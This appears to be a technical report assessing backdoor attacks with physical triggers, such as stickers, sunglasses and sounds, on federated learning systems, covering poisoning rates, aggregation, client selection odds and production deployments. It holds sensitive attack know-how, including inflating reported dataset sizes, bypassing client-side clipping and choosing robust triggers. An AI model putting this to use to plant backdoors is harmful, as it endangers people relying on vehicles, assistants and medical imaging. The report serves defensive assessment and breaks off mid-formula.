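# Backdoors with physical triggers in deployed federated learning systems

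## Backdoors, physical triggers and federated learning

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A model for reading road signs might identify every ordinary sign correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker is on it. The sticker is a physical trigger because it is part of the scene the camera records. Federated learning trains one shared model from updates that many phones, cars, hospitals or companies compute on data they keep to themselves. This makes backdoors harder to defend against, because the operator never sees the training data and so cannot search it for mislabelled stop signs with stickers.

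### How training ties a trigger to a wrong answer

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Given an image, it returns a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. It is trained on examples with known labels. A loss function measures how far the classifier's output for each example is from the label, and the training software adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the total loss. Training makes the parameters respond to anything in the images that reliably accompanies the label "stop", because this lowers the loss and the classifier is given no other definition of a stop sign.

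Poisoned examples exploit exactly this. Suppose that a training set holds n clean examples and m poisoned ones, and that each poisoned example shows the trigger and carries the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a study of face recognition with worn objects as triggers, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum of two parts:

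total loss = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ; x′ⱼ, yₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. The first sum is the clean loss, taken over the n clean images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The second is the attack loss, taken over the m poisoned images x′ⱼ, all with the target label yₜ. As long as the trigger is rare in the clean images, lowering one loss hardly raises the other, so training software that works as intended can find parameters that respond to the trigger without changing the answers on clean images.

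The share m/(n + m) is the poisoning rate, which determines the weight of the attack loss. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that, in tests with handwritten digits, a higher rate made the backdoor more reliable but also increased errors on clean images. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to keep the rate low.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Neither means much alone. If the target label is "speed limit", a model that gives every picture that label has an attack success rate of 100%, but users would quickly notice its errors. The rate can also be above zero without a backdoor. If a tenth of the triggered test images truly belong to the target class, an accurate model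 with no backdoor scores about 10%.

### The sticky note on the stop sign

Backdoor researchers usually trace their field to a road-sign experiment in *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In the experiment's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. The data were 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues edited a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, onto signs in the training images and changed the labels. They scaled the square to the sign but could not match the sign's angle.

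On test images edited in the same way, the model classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A reviewer who compared accuracy class by class might have noticed these drops.

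They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Evidence about backdoors comes in three kinds that do not substitute for one another: triggers edited into images, physical triggers recorded by a sensor, and tests on a running federated system. The *BadNets* road-sign experiment provides plenty of the first kind, including its 90.3% success rate, but only one example of the second, the photograph. The 95% is the probability that the model assigned to that photograph, and it does not measure how often the note would work from another distance, at dusk or in rain. The experiment provides no evidence of the third kind, because the contractor controlled all of the training.

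### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A sticker can also fool a model that nobody tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker modifies after training so that the model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in honestly trained models. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) write that an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries between a model's classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries during training.

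The pattern on an adversarial sticker has to suit the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker who can poison training is free to choose the trigger, even an everyday object. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. He would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards if he used adversarial modifications, but with a backdoor in the shared model, every car that passed an unaltered billboard would make the mistake.

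When a sticker causes errors, a defender can test for a backdoor by comparing the model with one that had no chance to learn the sticker. In one road-sign experiment, where the attack aimed to cause any wrong label, a yellow square lowered the honest model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored model's accuracy on images with the square was 1.3%. Without the honest model as a control, a defender would attribute some of the errors caused by the square itself to a backdoor. The operator of a federated system may find this control hard to get, because it cannot retrain on data that it does not hold. It would have to run the federation again without the suspect participants.

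### How a trigger reaches the model

A digital trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the data after capture, like the yellow square in the edited test images. To use it against a working system, the attacker must alter the image between the camera and the model. Wenger and colleagues call this run-time access to the image pipeline a rather strong assumption, and *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on backdoors in object detection, also treats the need to edit images as a weakness of digital triggers in real use. If the camera, cable and model are sealed in one unit, the attacker has few ways to alter the image.

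The other triggers need no such access. A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the content. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels all cars with a racing stripe as birds. Once the model has learned this, the attacker need not be present, because any owner of such a car can set off the backdoor. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors in federated learning, makes the same distinction, stating that a pattern trigger requires altered data in both training and use, while a semantic trigger requires it only in training.

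A physical trigger is an object, light, sound or other feature of the scene that the sensor records, like the real Post-it note. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), for example, the attacker cannot edit the recording of a voice command and can only make a sound in the room, which the microphone picks up along with the speech.

A sensor-level trigger disturbs the sensor or its readings and leaves the scene unchanged. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, includes the use of sound to distort a camera's image. Such a disturbance becomes a backdoor trigger only if poisoned examples have taught a model to give the target label when the distortion appears. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware inside laser scanners, distinguishes a neural backdoor, which is in the model that processes the sensor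 data, from false upstream data, which can mislead any model. An assessor who discovers that a sensor is easy to disturb has found a weakness, and perhaps a possible trigger, but not a backdoor.

These categories overlap. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) treats the physical backdoor as a special case of the semantic one. Sunglasses, for example, are a semantic trigger because of their content, and they are also a physical trigger when a person wears them in front of the camera. If an experimenter pastes them into a photograph instead, the result is evidence about edited images, whatever the paper calls it. The difference matters because real objects behave less predictably than pasted ones. According to a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), physical objects work well as triggers under many conditions but are sensitive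 to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

In a common simplification, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. With a physical trigger, an attacker can control the test data by holding up an object, and a naturally occurring semantic trigger requires no control of the test data. A reviewer who takes "control of the test data" to mean access to files or memory will wrongly conclude that a locked-down device is safe.

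### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google for data on phones. The participants are clients, and a central server coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide into five steps:

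1. The server selects clients that meet its conditions. A phone, for instance, may have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, and it may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server applies the combined update, which gives the global model for the next round.

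The formula for the fourth step is the aggregation rule. In federated averaging it is a weighted mean. Let w be the current global model, wₖ the model that client k has after its local training, nₖ the number of training examples on that client and n the total over the clients in the round. The next global model w′ is then

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (wₖ − w)

The two forms are equal because the weights add up to one. The second form shows why the difference wₖ − w is called an "update".

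Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples each train a model with a parameter that starts at 2.00, and their local values become 2.40, 2.20 and 1.90. Weighting each value by the client's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) gives a new value of 0.24 + 0.66 + 1.14 = 2.04. The smallest client made the largest change, 0.40, but its weight reduced that change's contribution to 0.04. Real systems repeat this calculation for millions of parameters.

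Each client's weight depends on the dataset size it reports. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious client can lie about this size to gain influence. If the first client in the example claimed 900 examples instead of 100, its weight would rise to one half and the new value would be 2.20, a shift five times as large. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the server verifies or caps the counts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a variant that gives every selected client the same weight, so a false count does not increase a client's influence.

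The server never receives a photograph or a label, and in systems with secure aggregation it sees only the sum of the clients' updates, not the individual updates. Avent and colleagues describe the usual checks before release: tests on standard or held-out client data, manual quality checks, live comparisons with the old model and a staged rollout. These can all catch a model that performs badly, but a backdoored model performs well on ordinary inputs, so they will miss the backdoor unless one of them happens to include the trigger.

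### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and uneven clients

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples while the client's training software runs as intended. This may require no break-in. Vassilev and colleagues cite the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector later overlooks a real attack. This example shows that poisoned data can enter through the sensors, although it does not involve a backdoor with a trigger. The attacker may also control the labels. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call poisoning dirty-label when the labels are wrong and clean-label when the attacker alters only the content, which is harder to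 spot.

In model poisoning, unlike data poisoning, the attacker controls a client's training or the update it sends, and can change the update's values directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the term and argue that federated learning is vulnerable to this by design because the server cannot check how a client produced its update. Either method can plant a backdoor with a physical trigger. An experiment that used real objects as triggers may still have assumed an attacker with full control of the client software, so a reviewer has to check the type of trigger and the attacker's access separately.

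In a federation, the poisoning rate depends on whether it is calculated over one client's data or all clients' data. If a client holds 100 of the 1,000 examples and poisons 50 of them, the rate is 50% for that client but 5% for the federation.

A client's influence on the model depends on the kind of federation. Cross-silo federations join a few organisations, such as hospitals, typically between 2 and 100 according to Avent and colleagues. The server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round. Cross-device federations, such as the one for Google's Gboard keyboard, draw on a million to ten billion phones or other devices. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. If clients are weighted equally, one compromised hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the update in every round. One compromised phone in a round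 of a thousand supplies a thousandth of the update, probably in only one round.

Honest clients also hold differently distributed, or "non-IID", data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish differences in labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), features (phones that photograph cities or countryside) and quantity. They warn that defences which look for outliers may struggle to tell this natural variation from an attack. Physical and semantic triggers probably make this harder, since they are often ordinary things. Phones in a sunny region hold more photos of people in sunglasses, so an honest update that reflects this may look unusual.

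Most published experiments reproduce these conditions only in simulation. Avent and colleagues expected that most researchers in the field would not run production systems or have access to millions of devices, so they asked authors to state which aspects of the real setting a simulation captures. An experiment on a simulated federation does not count as a test on a running system, even if it trains on photographs of real objects.

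### The order of an assessment

An assessor must first establish which people or organisations can poison a client's data or updates, how many clients they could control, and how often the server would select those clients. If no one can poison a client, an attacker cannot plant a backdoor through the federation. The assessor must then check the sensors, because a trigger that the camera, microphone or receiver cannot register in normal use is no threat to that system, however well it works in edited files.

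Once those questions are answered, the assessor can ask whether the backdoor enters the shared model and stays there, since averaging with honest updates may dilute it and later rounds may erase it. Last, the assessor has to ask whether anyone has tested the defences against the attacker, trigger and kind of federation already identified. A defence that stopped a backdoor triggered by a pasted square, in a simulation with evenly distributed data, may do nothing against one triggered by a pair of sunglasses in a federation whose clients hold different kinds of data.

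## Who can poison a deployed system, and how often

Before judging an attack on a federated system, an assessor needs to know which sensors produce the training data, where the labels come from, how many clients there are, how many the server selects per round, how soon it can select the same client again, who computes the updates, and how the server combines them. Operators rarely publish all of this.

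Google has published most of the information needed to work out who could poison the model that detects "Hey Google" on Android phones, and how often. *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022) describes training on short recordings that phones made when the voice assistant activated or nearly activated. Only phones whose owners had opted in kept these recordings. They kept them for up to 63 days, and the median phone held 175. Nearly 300,000 phones checked in per day. The server selected 400 per round, and a phone could contribute to a given training task at most once in 24 hours. Training took up to 2,000 rounds, or about a week.

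These figures allow a rough estimate of how often one phone takes part. Two thousand rounds of 400 phones give 800,000 places to fill. If the same 300,000 phones checked in every day, each would fill between two and three places on average, and the daily limit would cap any one phone at about seven. Avent and colleagues expect a cross-device client to take part only once, so a reviewer should ask before assuming that phones take part repeatedly.

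The description also reveals a way to poison the system without going through the phones. In the version that cut false activations the most, Google combined the phones' model, weighted 0.1, with one trained on its own servers, weighted 1.0, so the phones supplied about one eleventh of the result. The server's training data included audio from YouTube, where anyone can upload a video.

### Which running systems learn from sensors

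A physical trigger matters only where a camera, microphone or other sensor supplies the model's input. That rules out most of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which is the best-known federated system. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that Google now uses federated learning with differential privacy to train every Gboard language model that learns from user data. Differential privacy limits how much any one user's data can affect a model. The Gboard models predict and correct typed text, so a trigger would have to be a word or phrase.

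Dictation is the exception. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Gboard stores recordings and transcripts of dictation on the phone and uses federated learning, which is on by default, to improve both its speech and typing models. Google says elsewhere that it still trains most of its speech models conventionally, on recordings kept on its servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes Apple in a short list of deployed systems, noting that it has used federated learning for Siri's personalised speech recognition and for its QuickType keyboard. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) describes another Apple project, which trains a model to select apps. The model learns from how people use their devices, so an object in the room cannot act as a trigger.

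Google Assistant is the only one of these consumer systems that learns from a camera. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* explains that some smart home devices use gestures, gaze and lip movement to detect when someone is addressing them. If the owner turns the setting on, the device stores images for up to 63 days and uses them in federated training. An attacker's target label would presumably be "activate". The page is undated, so an assessor should check that the programme still runs in this form.

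The best-documented federation for vehicles has only two clients, each a large training system rather than a car. Each client holds driving data that privacy laws may keep from crossing borders. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* reports that the system had been in production for over a year and had released a dozen models, including one that detects traffic lights and signs, one that predicts obstacles from radar, and one that uses several cameras to find barriers in car parks. The server takes updates from the clients in turn instead of averaging them, so a poisoned update would enter the global model undiluted, although the other client's next update might weaken it. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* also mentions car makers that train across fleets of vehicles, but it names none of them.

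Hospitals make up much of the cross-silo activity, and many of their projects are still trials. Dana-Farber and three other American cancer centres announced a federated platform for the Cancer AI Alliance, which works mainly with clinical data. Fred Hutch (2026), another member, wrote in March that its researchers were still testing whether the platform speeds up research. Taiwan's health ministry, which NVIDIA lists as a user, has completed a proof of concept with 16 hospitals and plans to extend it to 100. Medical imaging is more relevant to physical triggers, because a scanner records whatever is on or in the patient. FLIP, an open-source platform included in a 2026 programme of talks from NVIDIA, connects to the image archives of British public hospitals. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review, found real clinical deployment in only 13% of the studies it covered.

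Organisational controls also matter in these federations. A participant in the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) said that regulated companies already have procedures for approving models, and that approval and monitoring were the main difficulty. Systems that keep learning from new data need separate approval. An assessor should check whether each new version goes through that process, since an attacker who failed to poison the first version may get another chance with the next.

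Banks and drug makers also run or test federations, but they train on data about transactions and molecules, which cannot contain a physical trigger. There is little evidence about wearables. The list by Daly and colleagues includes no model trained on a watch's sensors, but it also omits Google Assistant, so it cannot show that no such model exists.

All of this evidence concerns exposure. Google's and NVIDIA's accounts describe how running systems work, but they report no test in which someone tried to plant a backdoor, whether with a physical trigger or another kind.

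### Two attackers that fit production systems

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) asked which attackers a production federated learning system realistically faces. They classified attackers by three properties: whether the attacker can alter only a client's data or also its updates, whether the attacker can see the global model, and whether the attack happens once or continues during training. They considered two of the eight combinations practical.

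| | Offline data poisoning | Online model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Alters the data on compromised clients but leaves the training software intact | Breaks into the client and sets the values of its update |
| View of the global model | Cannot see its parameters or outputs | Sees both whenever the server selects a compromised client |
| Timing | Once, before training starts | Repeatedly, adapting to the current model |
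| Compromised share in a cross-device federation | Up to about 0.1% of clients | Up to about 0.01% of clients |
| Poisoned data per client | Up to 100 times what an average client holds | Not applicable |
| Cross-silo federations | Practical | Unlikely, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software |

Their cross-device category includes federations with as few as 1,000 clients, but their sizes are otherwise similar to those given by Avent and colleagues. An ordinary cross-device client holds 50 to 1,000 examples.

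Their experiments concern untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs. The account of who can get into a client also applies to backdoors, since the attacker needs the same access, but the findings about damage do not, because a backdoor can succeed without lowering overall accuracy.

For a keyboard with a billion installations, even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and unlock costs about $25, so the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes, and would have to avoid Android's checks for tampered devices. The researchers point out that someone with such a network of phones could earn more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. They also assume that the operator can stop an attacker from registering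 large numbers of fake clients. These limits do not apply to a federation that admits clients without such checks.

The limits are based on earlier surveys and expert discussions, and two of the four authors work at Google. Nobody has measured how many clients attackers control. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also want more realistic tests, but they recommend assuming that 1% to 10% of clients are malicious. That is at least ten times the limit for data poisoning and a hundred times the limit for model poisoning. Part of the gap may come from the size of simulations. Chen and colleagues simulate 100 clients, so a single malicious client is already 1%, and the experiment cannot represent 0.1%.

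The percentage of compromised clients is not a useful measure in small federations. In NVIDIA's vehicle system, for example, one compromised client would be half of the federation. An assessor learns more by identifying who at each named client can change data or software.

Both types of attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider start from compromised clients, but an attacker with a physical trigger might not need any. A sticker on a stop sign at a busy intersection could enter the data of thousands of honest vehicles through their cameras, so the cost of breaking into devices does not limit such an attacker. The attack may still fail, because the honest vehicles might label the sign correctly as a stop sign.

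Google's newest system, which it now uses for Gboard, changes the threat model again. Daly and colleagues describe how phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to a server. The server computes the updates inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of its processors that hide the data from the operator. This is not federated learning as defined here, because the data leave the phone. Daly and colleagues still call it federated learning, under a broader definition based on the client's control over how others use its data.

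An attacker who has broken into a phone should no longer be able to choose the values of an update, since the phone does not compute one, but can still upload false examples. Of the two attackers in the table, mainly the data poisoner remains, unless someone breaks the protected hardware, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known weaknesses. The operator still cannot look through the uploaded examples for a trigger. It could perhaps add an automatic check to the program that processes them, but the paper does not describe one.

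### Who supplies the labels

Most backdoors with physical triggers require mislabeled training examples, and a person who can put a sticker on a stop sign does not necessarily control the sign's label in the training data. Clean-label poisoning works without wrong labels, but the attacker must meet other requirements.

When a phone keyboard learns to predict the next word, the label is whatever the user types next, so whoever holds the phone controls both the input and the label. Similarly, if a vehicle treats the driver's braking as evidence of a stop sign, a malicious driver could mislabel signs by choosing when to brake, without access to the software.

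Automatic labelling prevents the person at the sensor from choosing the label. Google's staff could not listen to the "Hey Google" recordings on people's phones, so Hard and colleagues labelled them with a "teacher" model trained earlier on Google's servers. Suppose that someone wants a certain chime to activate the assistant and plays it near a phone. The phone stores the sound only if it activates or nearly activates the assistant, which excludes most chimes. If the phone stores it, its label is the teacher's estimate of how closely it resembles "Hey Google".

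Hard and colleagues then removed examples whose labels were likely to be wrong. To find out which signals predicted a correct label, they had 117 people listen to their own recordings and annotate 11,908 of them. One useful signal was whether the user repeated the phrase a few seconds later, which suggests that the assistant had missed it. Another was whether a stronger model on the server had accepted the recording. The resulting rules discarded 60% of the data, and the remaining labels were 88% to 99% accurate.

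Google built this filter to catch honest mistakes, and it gives a malicious user only limited influence. Repeating a phrase or staying silent can affect whether the filter keeps an example, but it does not change the teacher's label. The teacher is the weak point, because if it reliably mislabels a sound, the new model will learn the same error from every phone that recorded the sound. Model poisoning is easier, because a client that runs the attacker's training code can ignore the teacher's labels.

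Staff label recordings that need expert judgement, as when a radiologist's report becomes the label for a scan. A person who sees a stop sign with a sticker on it will normally still label it "stop", which makes the poisoned example harmless and even teaches the model to ignore the sticker. To get a false label, the attacker needs someone inside the hospital, access to its records, or a place at the labelling company. One dishonest person at such a company might handle examples from many clients. In its account of its vehicle system, NVIDIA does not explain how the recordings are labelled. An assessor would need to know this before deciding whether a sticker on a real sign could harm the model that detects signs.

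### What the platforms offer against poisoning

Poisoned updates that reach the server must still get past the aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from academia. All 14 offer federated averaging, and five list no other rule. Chen and colleagues recorded no security guarantee for 11 of the platforms. The exceptions are Flower, IBM's platform and Alibaba's FedScope, which offer rules such as Krum that favour updates close to the others.

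The survey classes six of the 14, including Flower, as simulators only. Of the eight meant for real deployments, six have no listed guarantee, so the gap remains even when the simulators are excluded.

A platform's features are still weak evidence about any particular deployment. An operator may have added its own defences, or may never have turned on the platform's. The survey also omits FLARE, the NVIDIA software used in many of the hospital projects and in the vehicle system described above. The survey's only Google entry is a simulator.

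Google's production systems do more than average the updates. Hard and colleagues clipped the updates for "Hey Google", which means scaling down any update above a set size. For Gboard, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) combines clipping with random noise added on the server. The algorithm is designed for privacy, so the phone clips its own update before sending it, and an attacker who controls the phone can skip that step. A reviewer should therefore check whether the server also enforces the limit. Enforcing it there is harder when secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

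Seven of the surveyed platforms list secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry. Without it, the server can examine each update, but it needs a method for telling a malicious update from an unusual honest one.

### How often the server selects a malicious client

A compromised client can affect the model only in rounds for which the server selects it. Suppose a federation has N clients, of which c are malicious, and the server draws s of them at random for each round. The probability that a round includes at least one malicious client is

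P = 1 − C(N − c, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all s places go to honest clients. On average, a round includes s · c / N malicious clients.

Simulations commonly use 100 clients and draw 10 per round. If 5 of the 100 are malicious, the probability that a round includes none of them is 0.584, so about 42% of rounds include at least one. The probability that five given consecutive rounds all include at least one is 0.416 to the fifth power, or about 1.2%.

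Chen and colleagues give a much smaller number, 0.001%, for the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds in a federation that draws 10% of its clients per round. They call such an attack almost impossible. Their figure is 0.1 to the fifth power, the probability that the server selects one particular client five times in a row, so it applies to an attacker with a single device. An attacker with five devices needs the server to select at least one of them each round, and for that attacker the figure is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

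The 1.2% figure is the chance that a malicious client takes part in every one of five rounds fixed in advance. An attacker who can wait has better odds, because a training run of 1,000 rounds in the same federation would have about seven separate streaks of five or more rounds with a malicious client in each. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor requires such streaks or can survive on scattered contributions.

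Chen and colleagues are right that many published attacks assume too much. They calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round of ten. The exact number is 69 if the server cannot draw the same client twice, which is still most of the federation. When a paper reports an attack with a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, a reviewer can use the formula to calculate how many clients an attacker would have to compromise in the system under review.

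Real servers do not draw uniformly from all clients. They select only phones that meet their conditions at the time, and a compromised phone can stay idle and plugged in all day to qualify. If honest phones qualify a third of the time and compromised ones always do, a compromised share of 0.1% of all phones becomes about 0.3% of those available at any moment. The Gboard system that McMahan, Xu and Zhang describe uses a timer to keep a phone from returning too soon, for instance within three days. The timer prevents any single phone from joining consecutive rounds, but a group of phones can take turns. It runs on the phone, so a reviewer should ask what happens if an attacker disables it.

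In Google's newer system, a device's availability matters less because the server collects all the uploads before training begins. It can then use every device's data an equal number of times, spaced as far apart as possible. A poisoned upload is used as often as any other, even if the attacker's phone has been offline since the upload.

No operator has published figures like these for a large federation of vehicles, so this report uses an invented example from here on. In it, 100,000 vehicles learn to recognise road signs from their own cameras. Each round, the server draws 1,000 of them at random and gives each the same weight. An attacker has compromised 100 vehicles, or 0.1% of the fleet, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical upper limit for data poisoning.

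On average, one malicious vehicle takes part per round. About 37% of rounds have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The server selects any particular vehicle about once in 100 rounds. The chance that five given consecutive rounds all include a malicious vehicle is about 10%, compared with 1.2% in the federation of 100 clients, even though the malicious share is fifty times smaller among the vehicles. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the percentage of compromised clients without knowing how many clients the server draws per round.

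Each malicious vehicle supplies a thousandth of the round's update. If the server instead weighted vehicles by the number of examples they report, a vehicle with 100 times the average amount of data would supply about 9%. If the attacker had to break into the vehicles' software, the practical limit of 0.01% would allow only ten compromised vehicles, and about one round in ten would include at least one.

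## Objects in front of a camera as triggers

The attacker's choice of object partly determines whether a compromised phone or vehicle can plant a working backdoor with a physical trigger. Researchers' knowledge of suitable objects comes from models they trained centrally on one pooled dataset. They tested these models on edited images and photographs of real objects, but not in a federation.

### Seven objects on ten faces

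The most detailed experiment with worn objects is the face recognition study by Wenger and colleagues. Ten volunteers wore seven objects in turn: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers took 3,205 phone photographs of the volunteers, indoors and outdoors, including 535 with no trigger.

They assumed an attacker who can add mislabelled photographs of everyone in the dataset but cannot influence the training software. They took three pretrained face recognition networks of different design (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) and retrained the last two layers of each on photographs of the volunteers. For every object, they repeated the attack with each volunteer as the target label. The table gives the average attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets.

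| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

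Networks without a backdoor gave the target label to 10% of the triggered photographs, as expected with ten volunteers, and their clean accuracy was 99% to 100%. Every object except the earrings worked well as a trigger, and the weakest of these was white tape on DenseNet, at 81%. The backdoors barely affected clean accuracy on VGG16, but the dots and tattoos lowered it by 7 to 10 points on the other two networks, which is more than the negligible effect Wenger and colleagues report. A reviewer with a reliable earlier figure would notice such a drop, but in a federation it could also come from a change in which clients took part.

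To reach these success rates, the attacker had to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. The 100 compromised vehicles in the hypothetical fleet could not poison that much even if all their data were false, because they would supply only 0.1% of the training data, or about 9% if each held 100 times the average amount.

However, poisoning rates from a small dataset are a poor guide to a large one. The volunteers' training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so a rate of 25% amounts to about 140 poisoned images. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) reached 90% success under difficult conditions with 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 10,000, a rate of 0.5%.

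Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, closer to a client that holds only its own data. They combined the ten volunteers with 65 public figures and let the attacker poison only a quarter of the volunteers' photographs. The target label was one of the public figures. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

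Faces may be a special case, so the researchers ran a small test with nine kinds of everyday object and a smiley sticker as the trigger. The attack's success rate and the model's clean accuracy both reached about 90%. However, the clean images came from a public collection and the researchers took the triggered ones in their own surroundings, so the model may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart. Photographs of the same objects in the same rooms without the sticker would have shown whether it did.

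### Why earrings failed

Size does not explain why the earrings failed, because the tattoos were about as small and worked. Wenger and colleagues found that the parts of the image that most influenced the networks' predictions lay on the face, even when the person wore earrings. When they moved the earrings with editing software, the attack succeeded less often the further the earrings were from the centre of the face. Earrings in the middle of the face worked 99% of the time on VGG16, with no loss of clean accuracy. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck reduced success on the same network to 81% and 72%.

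Earrings had an attack success rate of 85% on DenseNet, but clean accuracy was only 63%, so they were not an effective trigger there either. The network apparently learned to associate other features of the poisoned photographs, instead of the earrings, with the target label, and so gave that label to many people who wore no earrings. A model with this kind of backdoor would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

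The result may depend on the researchers' choice to retrain only the last two layers. The earlier layers kept the features they had learned from faces and could hardly become more sensitive to ears. A federation that trains every layer might learn a trigger at the edge of the face, so an assessor should apply the finding that the trigger must be on the face only to partly retrained networks.

### From edited photographs to real scenes

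An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and a bandana into clean training images, and the resulting backdoors worked about as well on people actually wearing these items as on edited test images. So finding that a client's poisoned images were digitally edited does not show that the trigger is digital too.

The researchers also blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise. The sunglasses and the bandana kept working even when these changes noticeably lowered clean accuracy, but for some other triggers, attack success fell along with accuracy. In a small test with new videos of the volunteers, the bandana worked 95% of the time.

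Xue and colleagues object that people in the earlier photographs face the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test images closely resemble the poisoned training images. They photographed people with a black square, a black triangle or black-framed glasses on the face, in simple scenes and in complex ones that varied the angle, distance and lighting. With ordinary training on the poisoned photographs, the attack's average success rate was 91% to 96% in the simple scenes and 5% to 11% in the complex ones.

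The loss came from differences between the conditions in training and in use. Researchers often describe this kind of loss as a gap between digital and physical triggers, but the poisoned training images here were photographs of real objects. When a head turns, a square on it appears as a trapezium. At a greater distance it covers fewer pixels, and in shade its edges are fainter. A model that has seen the square only from the front can fit the training images well by relying on details that these changes remove. This is particularly likely with pasted triggers because the same few pixels recur in every poisoned image.

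The method that Xue and colleagues propose, called PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), varies the poisoned images at random during training. In the notation of the loss function given earlier, the attack loss becomes

Σⱼ E[ℓ(θ; T(x′ⱼ), yₜ)]

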